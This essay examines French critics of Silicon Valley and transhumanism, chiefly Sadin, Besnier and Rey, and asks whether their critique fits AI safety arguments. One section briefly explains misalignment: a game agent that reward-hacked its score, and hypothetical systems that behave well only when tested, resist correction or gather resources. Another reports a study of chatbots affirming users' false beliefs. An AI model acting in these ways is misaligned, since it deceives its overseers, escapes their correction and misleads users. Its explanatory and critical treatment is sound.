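# French essayists against Silicon Valley and transhumanism, and whether their critique fits AI safety arguments

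## The three writers, their books and the question at issue

Since the late 2000s, three French writers, Éric Sadin, Jean-Michel Besnier and Olivier Rey, have argued that the digital industry sells a view of human beings along with its products. In this view, forgetting, hesitation, ageing and even death are faults that technology exists to repair. The three differ in training and temperament, but all oppose transhumanism, the view that technology can and should greatly extend human capacities and lifespan. They also tend to treat talk of superintelligent machines and human extinction as part of the same outlook. People who work in AI safety, the field that tries to prevent serious harm from AI systems, also warn of these dangers and give their own reasons. The question is whether the three writers describe those reasons correctly.

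### Sadin, Besnier and Rey

Sadin came to technology from the arts. From 1999 to 2003 he edited *éc/artS*, a journal on artistic practice and new technologies. According to HKW's *Éric Sadin* (2019), a biographical note from a Berlin arts centre, he has published both poetic and theoretical texts and speaks regularly at Sciences Po in Paris. Sutherland (2025), in *Technocritique and its limits*, the most thorough academic study of him in English, cites two scholars who say that French news media quote him more often than any other critic of Silicon Valley. He has a larger following in the Spanish-speaking world than in English, and he tours there. In Buenos Aires in November 2026, he berated a generation of adults for abandoning their children to generative AI, as Fernández Irusta (2026) reported in *Si existe, Dios debería castigarnos haciendo desaparecer los smartphones por 24 horas*.

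Besnier is the academic philosopher of the three. Born in Caen in 1950, he taught at the Compiègne University of Technology from 1988 to 2001, then held a Sorbonne chair in the philosophy of information and communication technologies, and is now professor emeritus. According to Polytechnique Insights' *Jean-Michel Besnier*, he was also scientific director for science and society in a directorate of the French research ministry from 2009 to 2011. He argues with transhumanists in person, and wrote a question-and-answer book with one of their best-known French allies, the surgeon and entrepreneur Laurent Alexandre.

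Rey, born in 1964, is a mathematician turned philosopher at the CNRS, the French national research organisation. He has written two novels as well as essays on scale and on the rise of statistics. His book on transhumanism won the 2019 Prix Jacques Ellul, according to MDWiki's *Olivier Rey*. Ellul, a Protestant sociologist who died in 1994, influenced much of this writing. In a 1954 book, he described *la technique* as a logic of efficiency that spreads through every part of life and is governed by nothing outside itself. Sadin borrowed the title of his 2018 book on AI from Ellul's.

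The table gives the first French editions of the books that bear on the dispute.

| Year | Author | Title | In English |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2009 | Sadin | *Surveillance globale* | Global surveillance |
| 2009 | Besnier | *Demain les posthumains* | Tomorrow, the posthumans |
| 2012 | Besnier | *L'Homme simplifié* | Simplified man |
| 2013 | Sadin | *L'Humanité augmentée* | Augmented humanity |
| 2014 | Rey | *Une question de taille* | A question of size |
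| 2015 | Sadin | *La Vie algorithmique* | Algorithmic life |
| 2016 | Sadin | *La Silicolonisation du monde* | The silicolonisation of the world |
| 2016 | Besnier, with Alexandre | *Les robots font-ils l'amour ?* | Do robots make love? |
| 2016 | Rey | *Quand le monde s'est fait nombre* | When the world became number |
| 2018 | Sadin | *L'Intelligence artificielle ou l'enjeu du siècle* | Artificial intelligence, or the stake of the century |
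| 2018 | Rey | *Leurre et malheur du transhumanisme* | The lure and misfortune of transhumanism |
| 2023 | Sadin | *La Vie spectrale* | Spectral life |
| 2025 | Sadin | *Le Désert de nous-mêmes* | The desert of ourselves |

Reference works disagree on two of these dates. CCCB Lab's *Éric Sadin*, a profile from a Barcelona cultural centre, gives 2015 for both *La Vie algorithmique* and *La Silicolonisation du monde*, but that year is right only for the first. The library record for Sadin (2016), *La silicolonisation du monde*, shows a legal deposit in 2016, and Sutherland and the Berlin note give the same year. Besnier's *Demain les posthumains* is often dated 2010 or 2012, the years of the Fayard edition and of the paperback. But the poster for a Montpellier seminar of 12 May 2009, Besnier (2009), *Le langage au risque du posthumanisme*, already lists the book as his latest, published by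 Hachette. Besnier was therefore writing about posthumans more than thirteen years before the release of ChatGPT.

### What kind of book an essay is

In France an *essai* is a book of ideas for the general reader, and an essayist is someone newspapers and radio stations invite to interpret events. Essayists have more prestige than columnists do in Britain or the United States, and they don't need a university post. Sutherland places Sadin near the *nouveaux philosophes*, media-minded philosophers of the 1970s such as Bernard-Henri Lévy and André Glucksmann, who combined academic phrasing with moral denunciation and openly championed humanism.

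L'échappée, the small anarchist-leaning house that publishes most of Sadin's books, claims in its announcement of Sadin (2025), *Le Désert de nous-mêmes*, that each of his titles with the house has sold more than 15,000 copies. The figure comes from a sales pitch to booksellers, but even half that number would far exceed the readership of most journal articles. Transhumanism already had its own public when Deprez (2018) remarked in *Humain, transhumain* that the subject, almost unknown a few years earlier, now filled broadcasts, special issues and books.

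An essayist argues by giving examples, quoting earlier thinkers and coining names for what he thinks he sees. A research paper, by contrast, states a question, describes a method that others could repeat, and limits its conclusion to what the data support, and other specialists review it before publication. The opening of Sadin's latest book, translated into Spanish as *El desierto de nosotros mismos* (Sadin, 2026), is a good example of the essayist's method. It begins with a fable in which nightingales learn their songs through long practice, listening to their elders and competing with each other, until some of them announce automata that will produce songs on request. Nearly all the birds are delighted and give up singing at once. Sadin then turns to the launch of ChatGPT on 30 November 2022 and says that people behaved in the same way. To explain why, he goes back to Bentham's and Mill's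 utilitarianism and to the factory system, and draws on Marx, William Morris, Barthes, Marcuse and Baudrillard.

He also claims as fact that once people start to give up one of their faculties, the loss is irreversible, except among a few determined individuals or groups. He says history confirms this again and again, but he offers no measurement of any skill in any population, and some cases fit the claim poorly. For example, people still play chess, although computers have beaten the best players since the 1990s. The fable still has some value because it describes a temptation that many readers will recognise in themselves, but it can't show how many people give in to it or whether they can recover.

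Sutherland's verdict on Sadin's method is similarly mixed. He quotes another critic, Thibault Le Texier, who finds that Sadin declaims more than he argues, and he himself complains that Sadin uses history as a store of quotations and anecdotes. But he also credits Sadin with foresight. In 2018 Sadin predicted that chatbots and virtual assistants would become almost the only interface between people and reality, which sounded fanciful then but less so now. Libération (2025) introduced him as a prophet of doom to some and a clairvoyant whistle-blower to others.

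Besnier's aims are more modest. He opens a May 2023 lecture, *L'avenir du posthumanisme ou les limites de l'humain* (Besnier, 2023), by telling his audience that he will discuss representations, fantasies and the speculation that new technologies set off, and will not forecast anything. In a text on the prophecies of transhumanists, he takes even the exaggerated ones seriously because they shape public opinion, which increasingly guides decisions about which research to support. This is a sensible subject for a philosopher, but studying why people find a prediction attractive or frightening leaves open whether it is true.

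### The vocabulary of the dispute

*Solutionism* is the habit of treating social and human difficulties as technical problems with technical fixes. The writer Evgeny Morozov popularized the word in 2013 with *To Save Everything, Click Here*. One of his examples is a kitchen bin that photographs its contents and posts the pictures online so that friends can shame the owner into recycling. Morozov objects that solutionists propose answers before asking whether there is a problem, and so remove inefficiencies and ambiguities that people had good reason to keep.

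Richard Barbrook and Andy Cameron, two media theorists in London, coined the term *Californian ideology* in a 1995 essay. It described the mixture of hippie individualism and free-market zeal they found among technology entrepreneurs and writers on the American West Coast. Believers expected computer networks to free the individual and make government largely unnecessary. Barbrook and Cameron replied that public money, much of it military, had built the industry. Sadin's later term, *silicolonisation*, belongs to the same line of criticism and means the worldwide and largely voluntary adoption of Silicon Valley's business model and outlook.

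*Transhumanism* is older and less Californian than its critics sometimes suggest; a French engineer, Jean Coutrot, was already using the word in 1939. Rey defines the present-day programme in a 2019 lecture, published by the Institut Diderot as *L’avenir du transhumanisme* (2020). Until now, he says, people have used technology on the world outside them. Transhumanists want to combine every available technology and apply them all to the human constitution, to strengthen existing abilities, add new ones, and do away with infirmity, ageing and perhaps death. The result would be so different from us as to deserve another name, *posthuman*.

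Besnier uses *posthumanism* in two senses: the expectation that something no longer human will replace us, and the set of values that would replace Renaissance humanism. A third sense is common in English-language universities, where a posthumanist is usually a scholar who wants to stop treating the human being as the measure of everything else. Besnier has not always sounded opposed to posthumanism. According to the summary of the paperback edition of *Demain les posthumains* (Besnier, 2012), he sketches a "posthumanist" ethics free of the myths of classical humanism. By 2023 he feared that posthumanism had a future and was certain that this future was undesirable.

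The *Singularity* is a predicted moment when machine intelligence surpasses human intelligence and events become unpredictable. The mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge gave the idea its modern form in 1993, and the inventor Ray Kurzweil popularized it, predicting it for 2045. Besnier says in his lecture that transhumanists call for it as others once called for salvation.

An *existential risk* is a risk of human extinction or, in the philosopher Nick Bostrom's wider definition, of permanently losing humanity's long-term potential. Examples include a large asteroid and an engineered pandemic. The term covers dangers from any source, so a person can use it without any view on computers.

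### What AI safety researchers worry about

Developers train a modern AI system by rewarding some outputs over others, rather than writing its behaviour line by line, and then find out what it has learned. In 2016 researchers at OpenAI trained a program on a boat-racing game by rewarding its score. It circled in a lagoon, hitting the same targets, and never finished the race. Safety researchers call a mismatch between what a system pursues and what its makers wanted *misalignment*. They worry that the same thing could happen in a system that plans better than its supervisors, acts on real computers and real money, and behaves well in tests because it can tell it is being tested. Such a system might also resist correction or gather resources, since staying switched on and having more means are useful for almost any goal. In the worst case people would lose control for good, and some researchers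 think this could end in extinction. Many of them also worry about nearer harms, such as help with cyberattacks or biological weapons, and about how much power these systems could give their owners.

### Is the description fair?

Others besides the three writers are suspicious of such warnings. An essay in the French online review La Vie des idées (February 2025) treats as mythology the belief that growth in computing power alone will soon produce a general artificial intelligence able to surpass human beings. The essay finds this mythology in the open letter of March 2023, whose signatories, Elon Musk among them, warned of digital minds that might threaten humanity's future. It then turns to the philosopher Gilbert Simondon, who criticised the habit of imagining the robot as a double of man, with a soul and a separate life. Simondon's criticism would be a strong objection if the warnings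 depended on the machine having a soul. It hardly applies to the boat in the lagoon, which went wrong although nobody supposed that it had an inner life.

These writers place warnings of extinction inside a Californian creed, and the question is whether that describes the arguments fairly. The historical part of their charge is that the people who voiced, funded and publicised the worry moved in transhumanist circles and made their money or careers in Silicon Valley. Much of that could be true and the worry could still be sound. To dismiss the worry, a critic needs the stronger claim that it rests on transhumanist premises, so that anyone who rejects the dream of perfected human beings may also reject the danger. One way to test this claim is to remove those premises and see whether the argument still holds, for instance for a reader who wants no enhancement and is content to grow old and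 die. That requires reading the arguments themselves, which essayists who write about a whole civilisation do not always do.

The three also differ in how far their views are from those of the people they criticise. Sutherland observes that Sadin is surprisingly ready to take the industry's boasts about its machines at face value. Sadin's 2025 book has a chapter on what our role on Earth will be and another on the coming hegemony of robots.

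## How a business model becomes a worldview: Sadin's silicolonisation

Sadin's argument in *La Silicolonisation du monde* (2016) starts from how the digital industry makes money, which he says is by steering what people do. He holds that this business model has produced a doctrine in which people left to their own judgement choose badly and machines exist to correct them.

### From the bathroom scale to the state

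Much of the book is a history of Silicon Valley, which Pizarro Contreras (2021) retells with page references in *La filosofía de la técnica de Éric Sadin*. It begins with two Californias of the 1960s that disliked each other. One was the counterculture of San Francisco, which for Sadin peaked in the Summer of Love of 1967. The other was the university system, where Clark Kerr, president of the University of California, wanted to build a "knowledge industry". When the counterculture fell apart, its wish for liberation moved into personal computers, with Apple's Macintosh as the emblem, and then into the web companies of the 1990s. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the demand for security drew Google into collecting communications data on a vast scale, and from 2007 the smartphone made data the raw material of an economy. Barbrook and Cameron had covered the early part of this history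 in 1995. Sadin adds an account of what happened once sensors spread from the phone to the house, the car and the body.

A connected bathroom scale illustrates his account. The French company Withings released one in 2009 that sends the user's weight over the home network to an app. One reading is of little use, but a year of readings, combined with steps, pulse and sleep data from a watch, gives a fair picture of someone's habits, holidays and illnesses. At this stage, Sadin is concerned that devices now record moments that used to leave no trace. In *La silicolonización del mundo*, a review of the Spanish edition, Negro (2019) quotes his formula for the ambition: "The data economy is the integral economy of integral life."

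Software then interprets the readings by comparing the curve with the user's past readings and other people's curves, and labels it steady, rising or risky. The app can easily turn that label into advice, such as a smaller dinner, an evening walk or a visit to the doctor. In an interview with de las Heras (2022), Sadin dated the turning point to the early 2010s, when systems that could interpret data and make suggestions began to frame daily life for commercial ends. He added that people in logistics already receive instructions through signals.

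The money comes from the advice. The maker of the scale can sell a coaching subscription, or a partner can sell diet products as soon as the user's weight starts to rise. Insurers have an interest too. Since 2018, the American company John Hancock has included in all its life policies a programme that rewards customers who share data from fitness devices.

Sadin calls this economy *technoliberalism*. Ordinary commerce is limited because people spend much of the day sleeping, cooking or talking without buying anything. Once sensors and algorithms monitor those hours, any gesture may lead to a sale, and Negro explains that technoliberalism aims to have no limits on commerce at all. Sadin calls the accompanying politics *technolibertarianism*. Earlier libertarians wanted to free people from authority, whereas technolibertarians want algorithms to organise the world so smoothly that citizens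 no longer have to argue about common decisions. Sadin thinks this amounts to abolishing politics for the benefit of private companies.

The state is the last link in the chain. In 2013 Bpifrance, the French public investment bank, joined a $30 million funding round for Withings, so public money helped pay for the scale. Sadin singles out Bpifrance in his book and quotes one of its executives as saying that it is necessary to adapt to whatever Silicon Valley does.

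### Colonisation without conquest

In *World Siliconization*, an English extract from the book, Sadin acknowledges that *silicolonisation* differs from earlier colonisation. Colonisers used to take territory by force to exploit its resources and people, and they met either fierce resistance or self-interested cooperation. Now, he argues, a country's own leaders import the Californian model because they have decided that it has universal value and is the measure of a nation's economic vitality. He therefore calls the process "self-colonisation".

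Sadin sees two groups spreading this worldview, preachers and politicians. The preachers are industrialists, most economists, business schools, consultants and TED speakers, and he mocks them with church vocabulary (gospel, dogma, mass, priests). The politicians matter more to him. Left and right agree on the subject, and together they bring the spirit of Silicon Valley into public administration and fund "valleys" and start-up incubators on five continents. Sadin says they are leading the way with public money, and he rejects the common complaint that politicians understand nothing about technology and lag behind it.

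His best example is La French Tech, the French government's label for its start-up scene. The logo is a red origami cockerel, which Sadin finds stiff, ungainly and dated. He suspects it is an unconscious admission that France can't compete, because the cockerel will never become an eagle and the eagle will eventually eat it. He also rejects the idea that each country adapts the model to its own character, arguing that local differences are superficial and the underlying structure is the same everywhere. Speaking to the Argentine newspaper Perfil in November 2026, he contrasted President Javier Milei's project for an "agentic state", a government that hands work to AI agents, with what he considers the greatest quality of Argentines, their passion for other people.

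Sadin argues that colonised countries keep their land and their laws but lose the power to deliberate, because their leaders present the change as inevitable and rush it through. He argues that individuals also lose the autonomy of their judgement, because the business model works best when people no longer decide freely and spontaneously. Here he borrows from Hannah Arendt, who thought that totalitarian rule had to eliminate spontaneity. Negro considers this the most significant idea in the book.

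Sadin's account of the state is the most solid part of his thesis, because grants, labels and incubators leave records that show who paid for what. The colonial comparison is weaker. Sadin appeals to Frantz Fanon, the psychiatrist who linked colonial rule to mental illness, and then proposes a new illness, "psycho-siliconism", for people who desire Silicon Valley. But some of Fanon's case notes from Algeria concern people whom the police had tortured, and policemen who had tortured others. A minister who subsidises start-ups because he fears unemployment or dependence on American suppliers may be mistaken, but he has reasons that can be discussed, and calling them symptoms avoids that discussion.

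It is also unclear how unified the doctrine is. In *La sommation technologique*, Regnauld (2026) describes technologists whose tools fit projects of conservative restoration, but he treats them as one tendency among several and says that tech is not ideologically uniform. Sadin's "spirit of Silicon Valley" can include almost anyone who builds or funds software, so it is hard to say what would count as a counterexample. This matters for AI safety because Sadin places warnings of extinction within the same spirit.

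### A machine with the authority to say what is true

In *L'Intelligence artificielle ou l'enjeu du siècle* (2018), Sadin moves from the selling of advice to the authority behind it. He uses the term "artificial intelligence" for something wider than a branch of computer science. Pizarro Contreras explains that it refers to a worldwide system of phones, sensors, chatbots and programs that turns beings and things into numbers to manage them.

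This system has what Sadin calls an *aletheic* power, from *aletheia*, the Greek word for truth, because it determines what counts as true. Computers used to store and sort information and leave the conclusion to the user, but newer systems assess a situation and produce the conclusion themselves. People accept it because it comes as a number, and in a culture that reveres numbers, they mistake exactness for truth. They accept it more readily each time a suggestion turns out well. Sadin pairs this with a second power, named after *kairos*, the Greek word for the right moment. The system responds immediately to each event, records whether its last suggestion worked, and corrects itself with less and less human supervision.

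A navigation app, for example, shows the driver which road is fastest at the junction, when there is no time to check. It is usually correct, and after enough good trips the driver stops looking at maps. Sadin calls the exactness of computers a false truth, which seems wrong for a journey time that a clock can confirm. His point is stronger when the result depends on a goal that somebody chose. Programs that search large databases for the "best" candidate for a job rank people by a target that an employer or a software firm has set. "Best" is not a quantity like distance, so giving it a number makes a preference look like a finding.

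Sadin calls the result an "algorithmic leviathan". The all-powerful sovereign in Hobbes's 1651 treatise *Leviathan* ruled through fear, but Sadin's is amiable and takes the form of a film recommendation or a polite digital assistant. *Éric Sadin, La inteligencia Artificial o el desafío del siglo*, an Argentine review of the book, lists medicine, shopping, public administration and the economy among the areas under its pressure. Sadin fears that people may end up with no meaningful decisions to make even if every system does exactly what its owner wants. He adds that engineers, politicians and investors cannot foresee the overall effect of all these partial intelligences combined, which is much the same worry that some AI safety researchers have.

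Sadin thinks people want such a ruler because they are anxious. They have to make choices without knowing enough, and an artificial authority promises to relieve them of doubt and error. He traces this wish back to Pythagoras, who held that number governed all things, and follows it through Ramon Llull's logical art of about 1305, More's *Utopia*, Hobbes and Laplace. His account is quick and has the fault that Sutherland complained of in his use of history. Llull wanted to convert unbelievers by reasoned argument and Laplace was working on probability, so a shared liking for order doesn't make either of them a forerunner of companies like Netflix.

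### Ghosts and dead language

After the pandemic, Sadin turned his attention to the body. He told de las Heras that lockdown had moved many activities online and, more important to him, had made it seem normal to do them remotely. He expected the body and physical presence to fade gradually from work and social life. He develops this theme in *La Vie spectrale* (2023), whose subtitle links generative AI to the metaverse, the shared virtual world after which Facebook's owner had just renamed itself. The ghosts of the title are the disembodied images and voices among which, according to Sadin, we increasingly live. The metaverse soon lost most of its audience, and Sadin devoted *Le Désert de nous-mêmes* (2025) entirely to generative AI, which had gained one.

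In that book, the machine still advises us, but it now also speaks, writes and draws in our place. Sadin told Libération that he calls its output *thanatologos*, dead language, because a language model picks the word that has most often followed the previous one and so tends to repeat what people have already said. In his view, people speak by association, each in their own way, and there is freedom in not knowing what they will say next.

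The technical half of this is wrong, and the error affects the argument. A language model takes account of all the preceding text, often thousands of words. Almost no passage of that length has ever occurred before, so the model has no record of what usually came next. It calculates probabilities from patterns it learned in training, and normally picks from the likely words instead of always taking the most likely one. Further training by reward also moves it away from the average of what people have written. Sadin could still complain that the prose is bland, and many readers would agree with him. But he would have to show this by comparing texts, because blandness doesn't follow from the use of probabilities.

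His economic argument carries over more easily. He told Libération that in what he calls "linguistic capitalism", companies aim to sell subscriptions to machines that speak for us, and to build an intimate, continuous bond between each person and a machine that knows which words will move them, mainly to get them to buy things. This works like the bathroom scale, with conversation as the sensor. Users tell a chatbot about their health, work and marriage in full sentences, and the reply can diagnose a problem, give advice and recommend a product.

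Sadin's claims have also grown, as Sébastien Navarro notes in *L'IA et les chimpanzés du futur*, published in the French review À contretemps in January 2026. In 2018 Sadin said that AI was no "anthropological rupture" and that its effect was to organise the end of politics. By 2025 he thought a redefinition of the human being was already under way, and he was writing of "total power" in capital letters. He had been calmer still in *L'Humanité augmentée* (2013), which Pizarro Contreras quotes as asking readers to take up a conscious position towards the truths that machines impose on them, with neither alarm nor resignation. Sadin could reasonably defend the shift by pointing out that the technology changed more than his views did between 2013 and 2025.

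### Determinism and consent

In *Leyendo a Sadin. Segundo round*, Besonías (2026), a Spanish teacher, finds Sadin's view Manichaean and paralysing. He accuses Sadin of a certain determinism about the structures around us, which casts people as passive victims. But in his own classroom, he sees teenagers who were staring at a phone an hour earlier wake up and work when the task and the setting are right. He says adolescents are selective and far from stupid.

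Sadin has an answer to part of this. Pizarro Contreras shows that Sadin breaks with Ellul's idea that technology governs itself, and ties it to identifiable people, such as the businessmen who expand it and the engineers who build it without thinking about the consequences. *La Silicolonisation du monde* has a chapter on the responsibility of engineers. A strict determinist would have no reason to write one, because people are responsible only if they could have acted otherwise.

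He also holds users responsible. He told de las Heras that he rejects the term "surveillance capitalism", which the American scholar Shoshana Zuboff uses for an economy that extracts data about people in order to predict and modify their behaviour. He argued that surveillance in the proper sense serves discipline and is practised only by states, whereas the industry wants to enter our behaviour, usually with our consent, and look after our well-being. In his view, we absolve ourselves if we denounce only the giants. In the Libération interview he described a coalition of four parties: technology companies, politicians, the firms and public bodies that want to cut costs, and the billions of people who enjoy the convenience. For the same reason he dismissed the fashionable word "technofascism" as simplistic.

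So the users in Sadin's account choose to adopt the technology, but they never choose to give it up. In *Le Désert de nous-mêmes* he says that the industry succeeds by appealing to the weakness of our "lazy nature". He told Libération that we had two or three years left before it would be too late for good, and he believes that lost faculties never return. He now treats the outcome as inevitable because of human weakness rather than because of the machines, and this is just as hard to argue with. Besonías's teenagers are a small piece of evidence against it.

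Pizarro Contreras makes a deeper objection, that Sadin never settles on what autonomy is. Sometimes Sadin defends a new humanism, sometimes the legal and political gains of the modern age, and elsewhere he declares that Habermas's hope of a democracy based on reasoned discussion has failed. Pizarro Contreras imagines an entrepreneur who knows he is a capitalist, enjoys building apps and getting rich, and sees no reason to stop because a philosopher disapproves. If autonomy means acting on one's own convictions, this man is autonomous, and so is the customer who gladly lets an app plan dinner. Sadin needs a definition that separates help from domination. Autonomy could be defined as the ability to check a recommendation and refuse it without a heavy penalty. For example, the owner of a bathroom scale has that ability, but loses it if an insurer charges more to people who won't share their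 weight.

Ouellet (2023), in *Réflexion sur la subjectivité numérique à partir d’Éric Sadin*, criticises Sadin from the left and from a position closer to Sadin's own. He discusses two other books, from 2020 and 2021, in which Sadin describes an "individual tyrant" who feels all-powerful with a phone in his hand but has almost no power over his life. Ouellet accepts this diagnosis entirely, but objects that Sadin neglects social class. Sadin writes of individuals and multitudes, seldom of groups with opposed interests, and although his remedies depend on public money, he never analyses the state that would provide it. The 2025 book addresses this objection slightly by naming warehouse staff, delivery riders, drivers, call-centre workers and the badly paid people in poor countries who label data. However, it only lists them as victims, and its argument is still about "us". Ouellet also warns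 that Sadin's pretentious and bombastic prose becomes really tiring.

### Benefits and evidence

Andrada-Zurita reads Sadin as granting technology's advantages while dwelling on its risks, but Besonías thinks Sadin forgets the advantages. Besonías writes that without the technical progress that brought better medicine, food and working conditions, a Sadin from a working-class family might be spending twelve hours a day down a mine instead of publishing philosophy.

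Sadin's criticism applies to a way of paying for devices like the bathroom scale, though he often writes as if it applied to measurement itself. Doctors advise people with heart failure to weigh themselves every day, because a sudden gain in weight can mean that the body is retaining fluid. In a German trial of about 1,500 such patients, published in *The Lancet* in 2018, Friedrich Koehler and colleagues had half of them send their weight, blood pressure and heart rhythm daily to a medical centre staffed around the clock by doctors and nurses. Over a year, fewer of these patients died than in the group with usual care. An earlier American trial of a simpler telephone system had found no benefit, so the benefit probably depends on who reads the figures and what they do next. As in Sadin's chain, sensors recorded, software interpreted and somebody told the patient what to do, but the advice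 came from a clinic that was trying to keep the patient alive. These steps don't by themselves lead to the commercial one.

Sadin uses evidence carelessly. He told Libération that more than 70 per cent of the world's jobs are in services, while arguing that AI will destroy jobs without creating any. That share is about right for rich countries, but the world figure is closer to half. The Spanish edition of his 2018 book, as quoted by Pizarro Contreras, dates the publication of Descartes's *Meditations* to 1637, four years too early. Neither error refutes his thesis, but readers have to rely on his judgment of what is typical, and the errors give them some reason to doubt it. Navarro, who admires him, adds that he idealises the humanist past. The schools that Sadin wants to save from chatbots also drilled children into obedience, and under the Third Republic some teachers had pupils shoulder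 their rulers like rifles.

### What people ask chatbots

Sadin says that people are coming to rely on artificial "oracles" to enlighten and guide them in all circumstances, and that their minds submit as a result. He was right that people increasingly turn to AI for guidance. In September 2025, a team from OpenAI and the Harvard economist David Deming published *How People Use ChatGPT*, which used software to classify about a million conversations. ChatGPT then had some 700 million weekly users. About half of the messages asked for information or advice, and this kind of use was growing faster than requests to carry out a task.

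The details fit Sadin's argument less well. Only about 2 per cent of messages concerned relationships or personal reflection, the subjects one might take to the "psychological coach" he described to Libération, though at 18 billion messages a week that is still more than 300 million. In about two thirds of the requests for help with writing, users supplied their own text to be edited, criticised or translated, which means that many still write their own drafts.

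Asking for advice is also very different from submitting to it. In January 2026 Mrinank Sharma of Anthropic and three colleagues published *Who's in Charge?*, a study of 1.5 million conversations with the company's chatbot, Claude. They looked for exchanges that could distort a user's beliefs or values, or lead the user to act against them, for instance when Claude confirmed a persecution fantasy or wrote a message to a partner that the user then sent word for word. Fewer than one conversation in a thousand was a severe case. Milder cases were more common, at roughly one in fifty to one in seventy. The data come from a company with an interest in the result, and they don't show what most people did afterwards, so they can't establish an upper limit on the harm. On these figures, though, the kind of surrender Sadin describes is the exception among users.

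One finding is closer to Sadin's view. Users rated the conversations that carried these risks higher than the others. Ratings dropped when users had acted on the advice and showed signs of regret, but users who had apparently come to believe something false still rated those conversations well.

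## Why people might want to be replaced: Besnier on shame, weariness and inner life

Sadin thinks people hand their lives over to machines out of laziness, but Besnier suspects that many of them feel inferior to their own tools and are tired of being human. He builds this explanation from the work of the German philosopher Günther Anders and the French sociologist Alain Ehrenberg, and he thinks it accounts for the appeal of a future without human beings.

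### From shame to the wish to be made

In 1942 Anders, then a refugee in California, visited an exhibition of new machines with a friend. He noted in his diary that the friend fell silent, lowered his eyes and hid his hands behind his back, as if they were too clumsy to be seen beside such well-made things. Anders called this feeling *Promethean shame*, the sense of inferiority that humans have before the things they make. Although he had done nothing wrong, the friend was ashamed of having been born rather than made, with a body given to him by chance, while engineers had designed the machines around him for a purpose.

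In his 2023 lecture, Besnier connects this shame with another of Anders's ideas, the distress of being unique. A factory can replace a broken lamp with an identical one, but nobody can replace a person, so each of us dies for good. Anders tells of a dying man who asked whether anyone could preserve him like tinned fruit or find a spare man to take his place.

The idea of weariness comes from Ehrenberg's *La Fatigue d'être soi* (1998), "the fatigue of being oneself". Ehrenberg argues that depression has become the typical disorder of the age, replacing the guilt-ridden neuroses Freud described. He attributes this mostly to a social change, in which people who would once have suffered from prohibitions now suffer from having to decide for themselves who to be. Besnier adds machines to this explanation. He thinks humanity belittles itself before a world it has produced and can't keep up with,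 and that people may keep frantically busy to escape the resulting emptiness.

Someone who feels like this might well prefer being manufactured to being born. Nobody chooses to be born, or chooses the body and the death that come with birth. In *L'offensive transhumaniste contre la naissance*, a text from May 2019, Besnier calls birth "the passivity in us". He borrows from Arendt the idea that people who can't answer for the world they have made refuse to accept a child as a gift. In the lecture, he describes the transhumanist programme as a series of attempts to replace what we endure with what we make. Cloning and artificial wombs would replace birth, and drugs acting on the brain would remove suffering. Gene editing and tiny robots that attack tumours would deal with disease, and stem cells would regrow worn-out organs. If the body still failed, engineers would copy the contents of the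 brain onto silicon. Besnier concludes, as if it were obvious, that abolishing birth, suffering, illness, ageing and death would abolish the human being.

It is less obvious than he thinks, because much depends on how much one abolishes. Anaesthesia has spared people enormous suffering, and vaccination eradicated smallpox, without making anyone less human. In the 2019 text Besnier asks whether we should oppose assisted reproduction or go back to births without ultrasound, and answers "certainly not". So he needs to explain how a series of steps, many of them acceptable, can lead out of the human condition, and roughly at what point they do. His best clue is a change of aim. He writes that an obsession with living more has wiped out the ethical ambition of living well.

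Besnier offers little evidence for this psychology. He shows that some people talk this way by describing a meeting of transhumanists in Paris, where an American speaker, whom he thinks was the sociologist James Hughes, urged the audience to become more like machines. When a woman objected that we are conscious, the speaker threw up his arms, said "alas", and explained that consciousness had been useful under natural selection but was now a brake. But Besnier makes claims about the mood of whole societies, and he cites no survey or clinical study to support them. In the Pew Research Center's *Living to 120 and Beyond* (2013), 56 per cent of American adults said they would not want treatments that let them live to 120, against 38 per cent who would. In a later Pew survey, 78 per cent did not want a chip in the brain to improve their thinking. If people were ashamed of their bodies, more of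 them would presumably want these changes.

Those who do want such things may have simpler motives. One of Besnier's listeners, the literary scholar Claude Habib, asked who in the room wanted to suffer, grow old or be ill. Deprez reports that the Belgian philosopher Gilbert Hottois, who sympathised with transhumanism but did not call himself a transhumanist, held that the wish to escape ageing follows from the ordinary wish to go on living. Governments have another motive, which can be explained without shame or weariness. In 2002 the US National Science Foundation sponsored a report on combining nanotechnology, biotechnology, computing and cognitive science to improve human performance. Besnier calls the report the transhumanists' breviary. Hottois writes in *Humanisme, transhumanisme, posthumanisme* (2013) that it presents such improvement as the first condition for keeping the United States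 economically competitive and secure, and devotes one of its six main parts to national security.

Explanations by hidden motives are also easy to turn against the people who offer them. Besnier complains that his old debating partner Laurent Alexandre told someone who did not want to be immortal that this proved the person was depressed, and asks what one can do with arguments like that. His own diagnosis, that our age is too depressed to want to stay human, is open to the same complaint. Even if the diagnosis is right, it explains only why someone might welcome a successor to humanity. Shame before machines doesn't explain the many people who expect such a successor and dread it.

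### Glasses, pacemakers and bat genes

Besnier needs a way to reject augmentation without rejecting medicine. Michel Hannoun, a doctor and former member of parliament, pressed him on this after the lecture. Hannoun said that with his hip prosthesis, glasses, implants and stents, he already felt like an augmented man, though he was no transhumanist. Besnier replied that Hannoun was a repaired man. Glasses and a new hip restore abilities that people naturally have, and let the patient go on living by the norms of the species. An augmented man would have abilities that no human being has had. Besnier's examples are going without sleep for days on a new drug, sensing electric fields with shark genes, and navigating by echo with bat genes.

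He hesitates over whether a pacemaker counts as augmentation. He allows that one could just about call it that, because it works on its own inside the body, but it only maintains a mechanism that was already there. His hesitation shows that he judges a device by the ability that results, not by where it sits or how artificial it is.

The norms of the species are an unreliable standard, though. Nearly everyone loses the ability to focus on close objects in middle age, so a sixty-year-old with reading glasses sees better at close range than is normal at that age, but few people would call that augmentation. The British philosopher John Harris, whose case Hottois summarises, makes a similar point about memory. A drug that gave an old woman back the memory she had at thirty would repair her compared with her younger self and augment her compared with her friends. Harris also compares vaccination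 with adding genes that resist a disease. Both protect a healthy person against an infection that might otherwise kill, and most people regard vaccination as ordinary medicine. He concludes that there is no sharp line between therapy and enhancement, and that the difference can't settle what to allow.

The line between therapy and enhancement can be blurred and still separate clear cases, such as echolocation. Besnier could also borrow a better test from a report on human enhancement that the European Parliament commissioned in 2009. The report does not build the distinction into its definition of enhancement, but it notes, as Hottois records, that successful therapy ends with the cure, while enhancement serves desire and may never end. By this test, reading glasses are medicine, because a person who can read the page has what he wanted. Someone who wants to be cleverer than his rivals will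 want more as soon as they catch up.

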